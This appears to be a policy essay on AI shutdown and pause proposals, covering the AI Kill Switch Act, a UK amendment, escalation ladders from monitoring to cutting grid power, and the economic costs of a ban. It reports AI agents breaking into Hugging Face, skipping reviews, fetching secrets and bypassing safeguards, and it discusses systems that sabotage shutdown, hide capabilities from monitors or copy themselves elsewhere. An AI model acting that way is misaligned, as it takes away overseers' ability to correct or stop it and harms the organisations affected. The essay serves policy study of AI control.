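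Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that this objection applies only to a unilateral pause, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour one that included every relevant party. Amodei also argues that AI has great benefits and believes people can build it safely, and these reasons would apply to a worldwide ban too.

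Estimates of how much a waiting period would slow AI development are more troubling for a ban that stops large runs but leaves research free. Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. If developers waited this long throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, Lifland expects a median delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research and about four weeks to the automation of nearly all office work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay isn't longer because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

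These figures are forecasts from a model, and they compare a wait that applies to every new AI model with a single postponed run. Still, they suggest that a rule about how companies use their existing models could slow AI more than a short delay to the next large run. That counts against treating large runs as the only activity worth forbidding. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to seek an international agreement.

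## The case for stopping one AI system instead of the chips

A full shutdown or a ban on large training runs would restrict many companies that had done nothing wrong. That may be unnecessary in an emergency where one model or service is causing the harm, because stopping that system can deal with the harm and leave the rest running.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, is promoting a bill along these lines. In an article from Lieu's office, supporters argue that such laws would not prevent OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else from making products that help people. Four AI safety groups, including ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI, back the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, so the approach also appeals to people who worry about catastrophe. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 is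 something of a precedent, because it in effect took two Anthropic models out of service and left the rest of the industry running.

### The least disruptive stop that works

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sets out general principles for stopping AI systems. It starts from refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous. An AI system offers more places to intervene, from the chips and their power supply to the software and the network connections. The party with technical control at each level may not be the developer. Each level also has narrow and broad options. A network operator can block one internet address or disconnect many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

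CSET mainly advises policymakers that a broader intervention may cause more collateral damage, and that the right one depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block the criminal's address or close the account. Stopping an agent that has left its test environment without the company's knowledge may require several broader measures and more coordination. Whoever gives the order has to know the incident's source, the least disruptive measure that will halt it, who controls that measure, and how to reach them. Officials also need a way to check afterwards that the measure worked.

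Officials may not know in advance whether a narrow measure will halt the incident. Suppose that stopping one service costs $10 million and has an 80% chance of working, while closing the data centre costs $1 billion and is certain to work. Trying the narrow stop first is cheaper on average unless a failed attempt would give the system time to do more than about $4 billion of further damage. If the narrow stop has only a 20% chance of working, that threshold falls to about $240 million. It therefore makes sense to start with the narrow stop when it is reliable, or when officials would learn within minutes that it had failed.

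Companies are trying to shut down their own AI systems faster. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. An automatic shutdown saves the time it takes to find an engineer with the authority to act, but it will sometimes stop a service that was doing no harm.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act covers

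Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules for the largest AI companies and would update them every year.

The bill applies to a company that operates an AI system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power at current American cloud prices. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

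At an illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 40 million hours on an H100. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, that is enough for about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly sixty times the MIRI draft's limit on training runs. If cloud computing prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing before the bill applied, though the department could correct for this in its yearly update.

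Four kinds of "covered incident" would allow the government to act:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

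The department can issue an order only after an incident has occurred. But three of the four kinds of incident require no deaths or damage, so officials could often act before anyone was hurt.

The fourth definition is very broad. In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the British broadcaster LBC, Miller reports that AI agents at HelmGuard, where he works, changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews, and that one tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. If those agents ran on a covered model, an official could describe each episode as an AI system pursuing an unintended goal. Companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days, so they would either overwhelm the department with reports or interpret the definition narrowly.

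The bill also might not apply to the kind of incident that its sponsors cited when they announced it. It excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

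### From throttling to shutdown

Every covered company would have to keep the ability to cut off users, stop inference and shut the system down. In writing the rules, the department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, matched to how severe and immediate the danger is, from slowing the model's output or disabling one of its capabilities to suspending it and shutting it down. The company might also have to move operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version.

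Stopping one AI system would disrupt users much less than cutting power to the chips, because they could switch to a backup. For example, a hospital whose transcription software runs on a suspended model could go back to last year's version, which would be impossible with the chips off. This works only if the hospital's software still runs on the old model and the old model doesn't have the same fault.

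When it writes the rules, the department must also consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The part of the bill on emergency orders does not repeat this duty and requires only action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". A sensible official would think about hospitals and power stations anyway, but how well they were protected in an emergency would depend heavily on how well the department had prepared.

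Before issuing an order, the department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu explains that the company would then carry out the order itself, since the government would get no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance by audit, inspection or a review of the operating data.

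A company that thinks an order is mistaken has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime. The department has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. So a false alarm could easily last a week. A company that earned $10 billion a year from the model would lose about $190 million in that time, and the bill provides no compensation. Its customers would lose money too. But a false alarm that switched off every AI chip in the country, instead of one system, would cost far more.

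Fines are up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the section on emergency orders. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could hardly afford to defy an order. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, might lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. But the largest companies would have other reasons to comply, because the Attorney General could also take them to court and people harmed by their systems would probably sue.

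### The rival bills in Congress

Lieu's bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast. He wants a vote before this Congress ends on January 3. If the bill doesn't get one, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will be in a stronger position because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus and will control the chamber in January.

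The main alternative is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It relies mostly on audits and assessments of AI developers. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power is broader than Lieu's in one respect, because suspending development could stop a company from training its next model, while Lieu's bill covers systems already in service. The sponsors have also faced a dispute over state laws, some of which the FRONTIER Act would block as introduced. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a version that would keep the more protective state laws, but the text of that version has not appeared.

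Other members of Congress have also made proposals. Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a kill switch bill on September 16, but senators expected no early progress on any AI bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a bill under which the government's standards institute would develop ways to discover and control AI agents. Their bill could make Lieu's more useful, because officials must find an agent before they can order anyone to stop it.

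### Britain and California

The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would let a minister direct the shutdown of whole data centres or of single AI systems running in them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a failure or breach in an important computer network, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services.

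NC12 does not require the minister to try the narrower stop first, which is a weakness because closing a data centre could itself disrupt essential services. In other respects it is more thorough than Lieu's bill. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. Before reopening, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving a direction. The High Court could vary or cancel some enforcement measures and order compensation.

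By June 3, 2026, the House of Commons had not considered the amendment. It seems not to have adopted it later, because in September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. That power would also have covered data centres, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that the government resisted this proposal too, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

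The government put forward its own amendment on October 19. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. According to Miller, when the Bill came back to the Commons in late November, its new AI clause let the government gather information after an incident in which people lost control of an AI agent. An MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her.

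British ministers doubt that a domestic law could do much more. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, said in December that the most advanced systems come from the United States and China and that Britain might lose access to them if it regulated their developers by law, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. His first point limits NC12, since a British minister cannot close a data centre in Virginia, but it is a poor objection to a power over data centres in Britain, where a dangerous system might also be running. His second point is stronger against everyday rules than against a power that ministers would use only in a catastrophe.

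California is still only studying AI kill switches. On September 18 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and to consider a kill switch for advanced systems, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026). About two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have made companies build one. The newspaper reports that most experts think AI kill switches are impractical, because the systems run in many data centres with robust backups. Those are good reasons to doubt that cutting the power would work, but they matter less when a developer switches off its own service, because the developer controls the software in all of those data centres.

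### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, considers what American authorities could do if the developer did not or could not act. It arranges the possible responses in six escalating steps. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and the most costly.

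| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | Nobody notices the problem |
| 2. Disconnect from networks and cancel credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud company | Nobody has a full list of the system's accounts |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on hardware the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it, and a court order takes time |
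| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet and data centre companies | Many firms must act, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Lieu's bill would strengthen the second and third steps, and NC12 would strengthen the third and fourth. The whole-building shutdown that Scher and Thiergart rate as highly feasible is part of the fourth step. Their rating is reasonable if the operator cooperates. Colgan and colleagues address the case where the operator doesn't.

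The white paper gives four reasons why the earlier steps might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, it may be unable to act, somebody or something may have compromised its systems, or the people responsible may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. That criticism is fair where electricity is concerned, but a law naming one official to decide would help with slow agreement, which is the paper's own fourth reason.

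### Why officials could not cut the power quickly

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States had to stop an AI system tomorrow by cutting its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), the rules for the grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for the possibility that a computer in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away. The authorities might eventually get a court order, which Colgan and colleagues consider the realistic route if private companies won't act. But a judge would need evidence and the company would want to reply, so the order might come too late.

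Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, gives the Secretary of Energy authority over the temporary operation of the electricity system during emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). *The President and the Power Grid*, a law review article, describes it as a power to order the temporary connection of power plants and transmission lines. Its usual purpose is to keep electricity flowing when supplies are short. Cutting off one customer on a grid with plenty of electricity would be quite a different use of the power.

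The Energy Department has stretched this power before. It declared an emergency in Michigan over the Campbell power plant, although state and federal regulators had found that the grid did not need the plant, and lawsuits followed. A frightened enough president might do the same with a data centre and argue about it in court afterwards. Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened, but their argument is about a moderately dangerous system on hardware that investigators can identify. In that case, the utility's lawyers would probably want to check that the order was legal before anyone cut the power, which would take time even if it was.

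Cutting grid power alone would not stop the chips, because data centres have their own generators. Their customers expect them to run through a blackout, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept working. The government has relied on this backup power. During heat waves in 2026, the Energy Department allowed grid operators to direct large users, including data centres, to switch to their own generators, Spotlight PA (2026) reports. Those orders took the load off the grid while the computers stayed on. To stop the chips, somebody would also have to shut off the generators and batteries, either with the operator's help or by entering the building, so the last step on the ladder depends on the fourth.

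Congress could remove some of these obstacles by passing a law that authorises rapid disconnection and requires operators to install a switch that cuts both grid and backup power. The law might contain rules roughly like NC12's on equipment, secure lines and exercises.

### When the order cannot reach the system

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computers in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, its agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. The developer's licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but the developer has no control over the agent or the computers.

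Lieu's bill would be little help here. The developer is probably large enough for the bill to cover it, but it cannot stop a copy that it doesn't operate. The firm running the copy probably earns less than $500 million a year from the system, which would put it outside the emergency power. The bill requires the department to consider how developers make model weights available when it revises its definitions, so the department could close part of this gap, though not where the operator is anonymous or abroad.

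Running a model takes much less compute than training one, so a copy could be running at sites that are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those that train new models. If investigators cannot identify which system is responsible, they will not know who should receive the shutdown order.

A wider shutdown then becomes the fallback, and its size depends on how much investigators know. Suppose a dangerous system uses 1,000 chips in a data centre that has 100,000. If investigators can identify the chips, they need to stop only those 1,000. If they know only the building, they have to stop all 100,000. If they know only that the system is in one of ten such buildings, they have to stop a million. Even that would probably fail if the system could set itself up elsewhere before the order took effect, a case that Colgan and colleagues leave out of their analysis.

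Long before an emergency, governments could require better records of who is running what, so that any fallback shutdown could be smaller. Scher and Thiergart's register of chips would help investigators find the building and its owner. But no register would show which model was running on which chips, so governments that adopt a law like Lieu's would still need a lawful and rehearsed way to close a data centre.

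## The case against halting AI compute, even in part

Some people would leave the chips on, let companies train models of any size, and rely on developers to keep their products safe. Their objections to a full shutdown are easy to guess, but those to a training ban are more interesting because a ban would leave today's AI services running.

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most capable models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, wanted AI developed "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*), though he added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). The same week he told a software conference, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t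 need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). In August he had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but by September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, takes a more qualified position. In a post that The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes at length, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were that dangerous. He opposes having the government make everyone slow down. In passages that appear in The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*, he rejects both suspending antitrust law so that competitors can agree on a pace and creating an approval process that would override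 product liability. He thinks the market already punishes unreliable models. That is a fair point about ordinary accidents, but liability does little to prevent a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and it can't deter one after which nobody would be left to sue.

Both men have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips, and Sacks has invested in technology companies including SpaceX, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The other side has interests too. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that the investor Michael Burry called the slowdown proposal self-serving because it would protect the leading companies from competitors who are catching up.

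Most of the arguments are older than this dispute. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made several of them in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), written for an online debate that the blog Astral Codex Ten summarised. The pause that participants had in mind was close to today's proposals. It would have banned models that took more compute to train than GPT-4, but allowed smaller models and new uses of existing ones.

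### Forgone benefits in science and medicine

About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI much better than people at science might cure most of what kills them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the best version of this argument against a halt. Bostrom, a philosopher, knows the dangers of such systems and warned about them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

He first compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years on average. Under that assumption, building it raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than a guaranteed 40. If superintelligence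 added only 20 years of life, the limit would drop to 33%.

A temporary training ban is a form of delay, though, and in Bostrom's model some delay is sometimes best. The best length depends on how dangerous AI is at the start and how quickly safety research reduces the danger. It is often zero when the initial risk is low, and typically a few years when the risk is higher. On his figures, a person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year. If launching now carried a 20% risk of killing everyone, a year's delay would be justified if it cut that risk to about 18%. His argument therefore counts against a long ban during which safety research achieves little, but it can support a short one during which the research goes well. In many of his cases the best plan is to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, much later than the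 pause in the MIRI draft.

Bostrom counts only people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations could accept a very long delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, as he himself showed in 2003. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, finds the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. And since the MIRI draft allows narrow medical models, patients would lose only the discoveries that need better general models, though those might be the most valuable.

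A ban meant to be short might also last. In the 2023 debate Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Scher) pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. David Manheim, who favoured a pause, doubted that governments would keep a policy that everyone agreed had become pointless. But governments might well disagree about whether a policy had become pointless.

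### Rivals who do not stop

Sacks said of China, "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead." In June he put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

A six-month lead could last longer than six months after an American halt. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped. One explanation comes from an economist's model fitted to that estimate, in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, about 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from ideas that spread from the leader, so the follower slows down as the gap closes and there is less left to copy. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project expects limits on American companies to slow Chinese ones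 for the same reason. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and fewer good algorithms to steal. The United States could therefore stop alone for some months without losing its lead, but Sacks is right that it could not do so for years.

A longer ban would need China's agreement, which Sacks thinks is unlikely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues, however, that a moratorium is in a state's own interest if the harm from losing control of AI would be great enough compared with the gains from winning the race. It cites expert warnings, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the first global AI summit in 2023 as evidence that governments increasingly see the harm as that great. President Trump has heard the warnings and drawn the opposite conclusion, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September.

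Even a signed agreement might weaken with time. If one country secretly resumes training, the other has to notice and respond before the cheat catches up or takes the lead. Gan assumes that the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat could move faster each month. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. In his example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to a member after about 19 months. Doubling the cost of monitoring makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. Halving it keeps the agreement worthwhile for about 32 months, which is still short of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for.

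These numbers illustrate a model and do not predict what China would do. But they give supporters of a ban a reason to limit chip production too, because growth in compute shortens the response time.

### Safety research that needs new models

Belrose argued that researchers make AI safer by trying methods on real systems, finding what goes wrong and correcting it. A ban would leave them with old models. She thought the theoretical work done before capable models existed had mostly led to dead ends, and she expected a pause to bring that period back.

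This objection was stronger in 2023, when a ban would have confined researchers to GPT-4. They now have far more capable models to study, and these still misbehave in ways nobody has fully fixed, as OpenAI's agents showed in July. Safety researchers would have enough problems to work on for some time after a ban today.

It would also free chips for them. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would have companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from other AI research, so companies would have to publish the code and results from their safety work. A company that used its safety allowance to build better models would then give the benefit to its competitors. The group admits that researchers might keep the company's best methods out of their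 safety experiments to avoid publishing them.

More chips may not speed up safety research very much. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, assumes that safety research normally gets 5% of a company's compute. Giving it all of the compute, twenty times as much, would make it only about 2.7 times as fast, because the paper also assumes that returns diminish and that half of what researchers learn needs no dedicated compute. Nobody has measured the actual speedup.

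Belrose's objection is still a good argument against pausing too early. If safety researchers learn more from stronger models, a month of delay improves safety more when it comes later. The AI Futures Project agrees that the most valuable time to slow down is late, when AI models can help with the research. It is hard to recognise that time before it has passed.

### A sudden jump when the ban ends

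During a ban, factories would go on making chips and researchers might go on finding better algorithms. When the ban ended, companies could start using all the new chips and algorithms at the same time. Suppose the stock of chips tripled every year, as it did in 2025, and better algorithms also tripled what each chip could achieve every year. After two years, companies would have nine times as many chips, each able to achieve nine times as much, and could train models with 81 times the effective compute. Progress that would have come in small steps, with time to find and fix problems after each one, would come in one large step.

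Gan tests this argument by separating the danger of having a powerful model in use, which accumulates month by month, from the danger of each step up to a stronger one. In his scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Adding a 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance by almost five percentage points, even though he assumes safety research achieves nothing during the pause. This is because companies spend longer with a fairly harmless early model and then, with more chips, pass quickly through the most dangerous stages. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk instead, because a much more dangerous model is in use during the wait.

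The result holds only if taking a step twice as fast makes it no more dangerous. People who fear a sudden jump believe that faster steps are more dangerous, so the calculation will not reassure them. It does show that accumulated chips do not necessarily make an early pause harmful.

Governments could make the jump smaller by raising the training limit in stages or by restricting chip production during the ban. The jump would also be smaller if the ban led companies to buy fewer chips. Opponents who predict both a collapse in chip sales and a huge stockpile of unused computing power have to explain who would pay for the stockpile.

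### What has held since 2023

Belrose predicted that a training ban would lead to illegal laboratories, less cautious researchers moving abroad, and hostility between countries that paused and those that did not. No government has imposed such a ban, so most of the effects she predicted remain untested.

Some of her expectations can now be compared with events. She expected a culture war over when to lift a pause, and there is already one over whether to start it. Trump called the push for a slowdown a "sick conspiracy", and Sacks suggested it might be an "election-season psyop". She expected cheaper hardware to make a pause harder to enforce over time, and chips and algorithms have both improved quickly. She also expected companies to exploit the definition of a "frontier" model. That hasn't happened, because there is no ban to evade, but the shift towards post-training and inference gives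 them more ways to do it.

Belrose's reasons for thinking a pause unnecessary have held up less well than her practical objections to one. She took the good behaviour of language models as a sign that alignment was going fairly well, while other participants warned that a model could behave well towards people with power over it and still have different goals. Since then, AI models have bypassed their developers' safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’* lists these breaches among the reasons for the September dispute.

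### How a training ban costs money

Companies buy many of their chips to develop new models. Under a training ban they would need fewer chips and fewer data centres, even though inference would continue. Investors would also lose money on plans that assumed better models. If a company has borrowed to build a data centre for the models of 2028 and can run only those of 2026, it may not be able to charge enough to repay the loan. The economy would grow more slowly if businesses were counting on better models to raise their output.

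On the other side, developers would save the billions of dollars that large training runs cost. They could also turn the freed chips over to customers, which would make AI services cheaper or faster. A rough calculation from Gan's assumptions suggests that customers would be better off for about 13 months. He assumes that customers get 45% of a company's compute in normal times and that the value of the service rises with the square root of compute. If a pause gave customers all of the compute, the service would be worth about 49% more at first. Without the pause, however, new models would also have improved the service, and after 18 months customers would be getting less than half the value they could have had. The calculation assumes that progress is extremely fast and that companies keep adding chips at the old rate. With slower progress, customers would benefit for longer.

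Customers lose sooner if the chips go to safety research. In the policies Gan studies, a company first puts all its compute into safety research and then develops new models behind schedule. Customers lose between 4% and 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but between half and all of it over the first two years.

### One investor's forecast

No official body seems to have published an estimate of what a training ban would cost. The most detailed figures come from a May 2026 forecast by a private investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor. He published it because he was worried about his own shares.

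He imagines that an international agency strictly limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, though cheaper computing attracts more inference, and AI improves at a fifth of the speed it otherwise would. From 2030 it improves at half the unregulated speed. Without a pause, economic growth rises gradually to 30% a year by 2040. He offers that figure as what markets would believe in 2028 and not as his own estimate. Interest rates in 2029 are about 7% with the pause and 11% without any regulation, because a booming AI industry would compete for capital. His central forecast for American shares is:

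| Group of companies | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | −69% | −64% |
| Chip makers | −56% | −50% |
| AI applications | −44% | −34% |
| Large cloud companies | −34% | −24% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | −12% | −1% |
| Whole S&P 500 | −28% | −18% |

The immediate loss would be about $20 trillion. Companies outside AI would recover almost completely within a year, partly because markets would probably overreact at first.

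Almost all of the loss comes after the pause, because slower growth compounds for a decade. AI companies forgo about $1.8 trillion of revenue in 2028 and 2029, but $175 trillion in 2040 alone. This is also why a four-year pause lowers the S&P 500 by only two percentage points more than a one-year pause. The forecast reflects investors learning that governments will regulate AI from then on. A ban that investors expected to be lifted completely would probably do less damage.

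The growth assumption is also at the top of the range. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). If markets expected less from AI in 2028, AI shares would be worth less before a pause and would have less value to lose. Investors reacted mildly to Amodei's proposal in September. Asianet Newsable reported that Wall Street expected data centre construction to continue largely as planned, but the proposal was for a voluntary slowdown, which threatens chip sales much less than a ban would.

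Whether a ban is worth a $20 trillion loss depends on how much risk it removes. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) describes the economist Charles Jones's approach to this question. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. For about 340 million Americans that comes to $34 trillion, so a ban that removed a 0.6% risk of everyone dying would be worth about as much as the forecast loss. The comparison is crude, because regulators normally apply the $10 million figure to tiny risks, which people can afford to pay to avoid, and because a fall in share prices overstates the loss to society if part of it reflects lower prices for customers.

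### How much progress would continue without new models

In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, a September forum post that drew no replies, Guthmann (2026) asks for a number that all these estimates lack. If large training runs stopped but the best existing models were free for anyone to use, how much more slowly would economic growth and AI's abilities rise over one year, or five? Companies could still fine-tune the models, improve the software that lets them use tools, reorganise work around them, and run data centres more efficiently.

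The cost of a training ban is the difference between progress with new models and progress without them. If AI would add 2% to a country's output next year with new models and 1.5% without, the ban would cost 0.5% of output that year. The gap would probably widen later, as companies used up the easier improvements available without new models. The Bayesian Investor forecast includes a guess at the share of AI's near-term value that requires new training runs. Raising that guess from 25% to 80% increases the predicted immediate fall in the S&P 500 from 22% to 31%.

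Companies could measure part of the answer now by keeping one group of staff on last year's model while improving its tools and training, giving another group each new model as it appears, and comparing their output. The test would have to follow the limits of the actual ban. Guthmann suggests allowing each team to fine-tune with a hundredth of the compute that trained the original model. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is 10^24 FLOP, ten times what the MIRI draft permits for post-training, so more of the benefit would be lost under that draft than he assumes.

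## How much economic value would be lost if AI chips stopped

A full shutdown would cost more than a ban on training because people would also lose the models they already use. Public figures on chips, prices, revenue and working time give a wide range of rough estimates for that loss.

### Rent, revenue and benefit to users

The easiest measure of the loss is the rental value of the idle chips, which is what their owners could have charged by the hour. It covers every chip, including those companies use themselves, and can be calculated from market prices. But it values an hour of chip time at exactly its price, so a chip helping an engineer keep a factory open counts the same as one running an experiment that would have failed.

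Revenue is what customers pay for AI services. It excludes free use, AI inside other products (such as the system that chooses what to show on Instagram), training, and experiments.

Users also benefit beyond what they pay. This benefit, called consumer surplus, is the most a user would have been willing to pay minus the actual price. For a cheap service that many people rely on, it can be much larger than revenue. It is the hardest of these measures to estimate because it doesn't appear in transaction records.

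The measures overlap, so adding them exaggerates the loss. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month for a chatbot but would have paid up to $50, and the developer spends $12 of the $20 on renting chips. If the service stops for a month and both payments stop with it, the customer is $30 worse off, the developer $8 and the owner of the chips $12, for a total loss of $50. Adding the rent ($12), the revenue ($20) and the customer's surplus ($30) gives $62, which counts the rent twice because it comes out of the revenue. Estimates based on time saved overlap even more, since the value of a saved hour includes the part that the user paid for.

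### A stop of one day and of thirty days

The rental calculation needs a number of chips and a price. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Installation takes time, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The lower figure is also roughly what the chip companies had sold by mid-2025. That sales total grew 2.6-fold over the following year, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT about Epoch AI's latest data. By mid-2026, then, the companies had sold the equivalent of about 31 million H100s.

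Most of those chips should be running by now, and newer ones are running too. Google's chip supplier, Broadcom, shipped the equivalent of another 2 million H100s in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. So 31 million is probably a little low for December.

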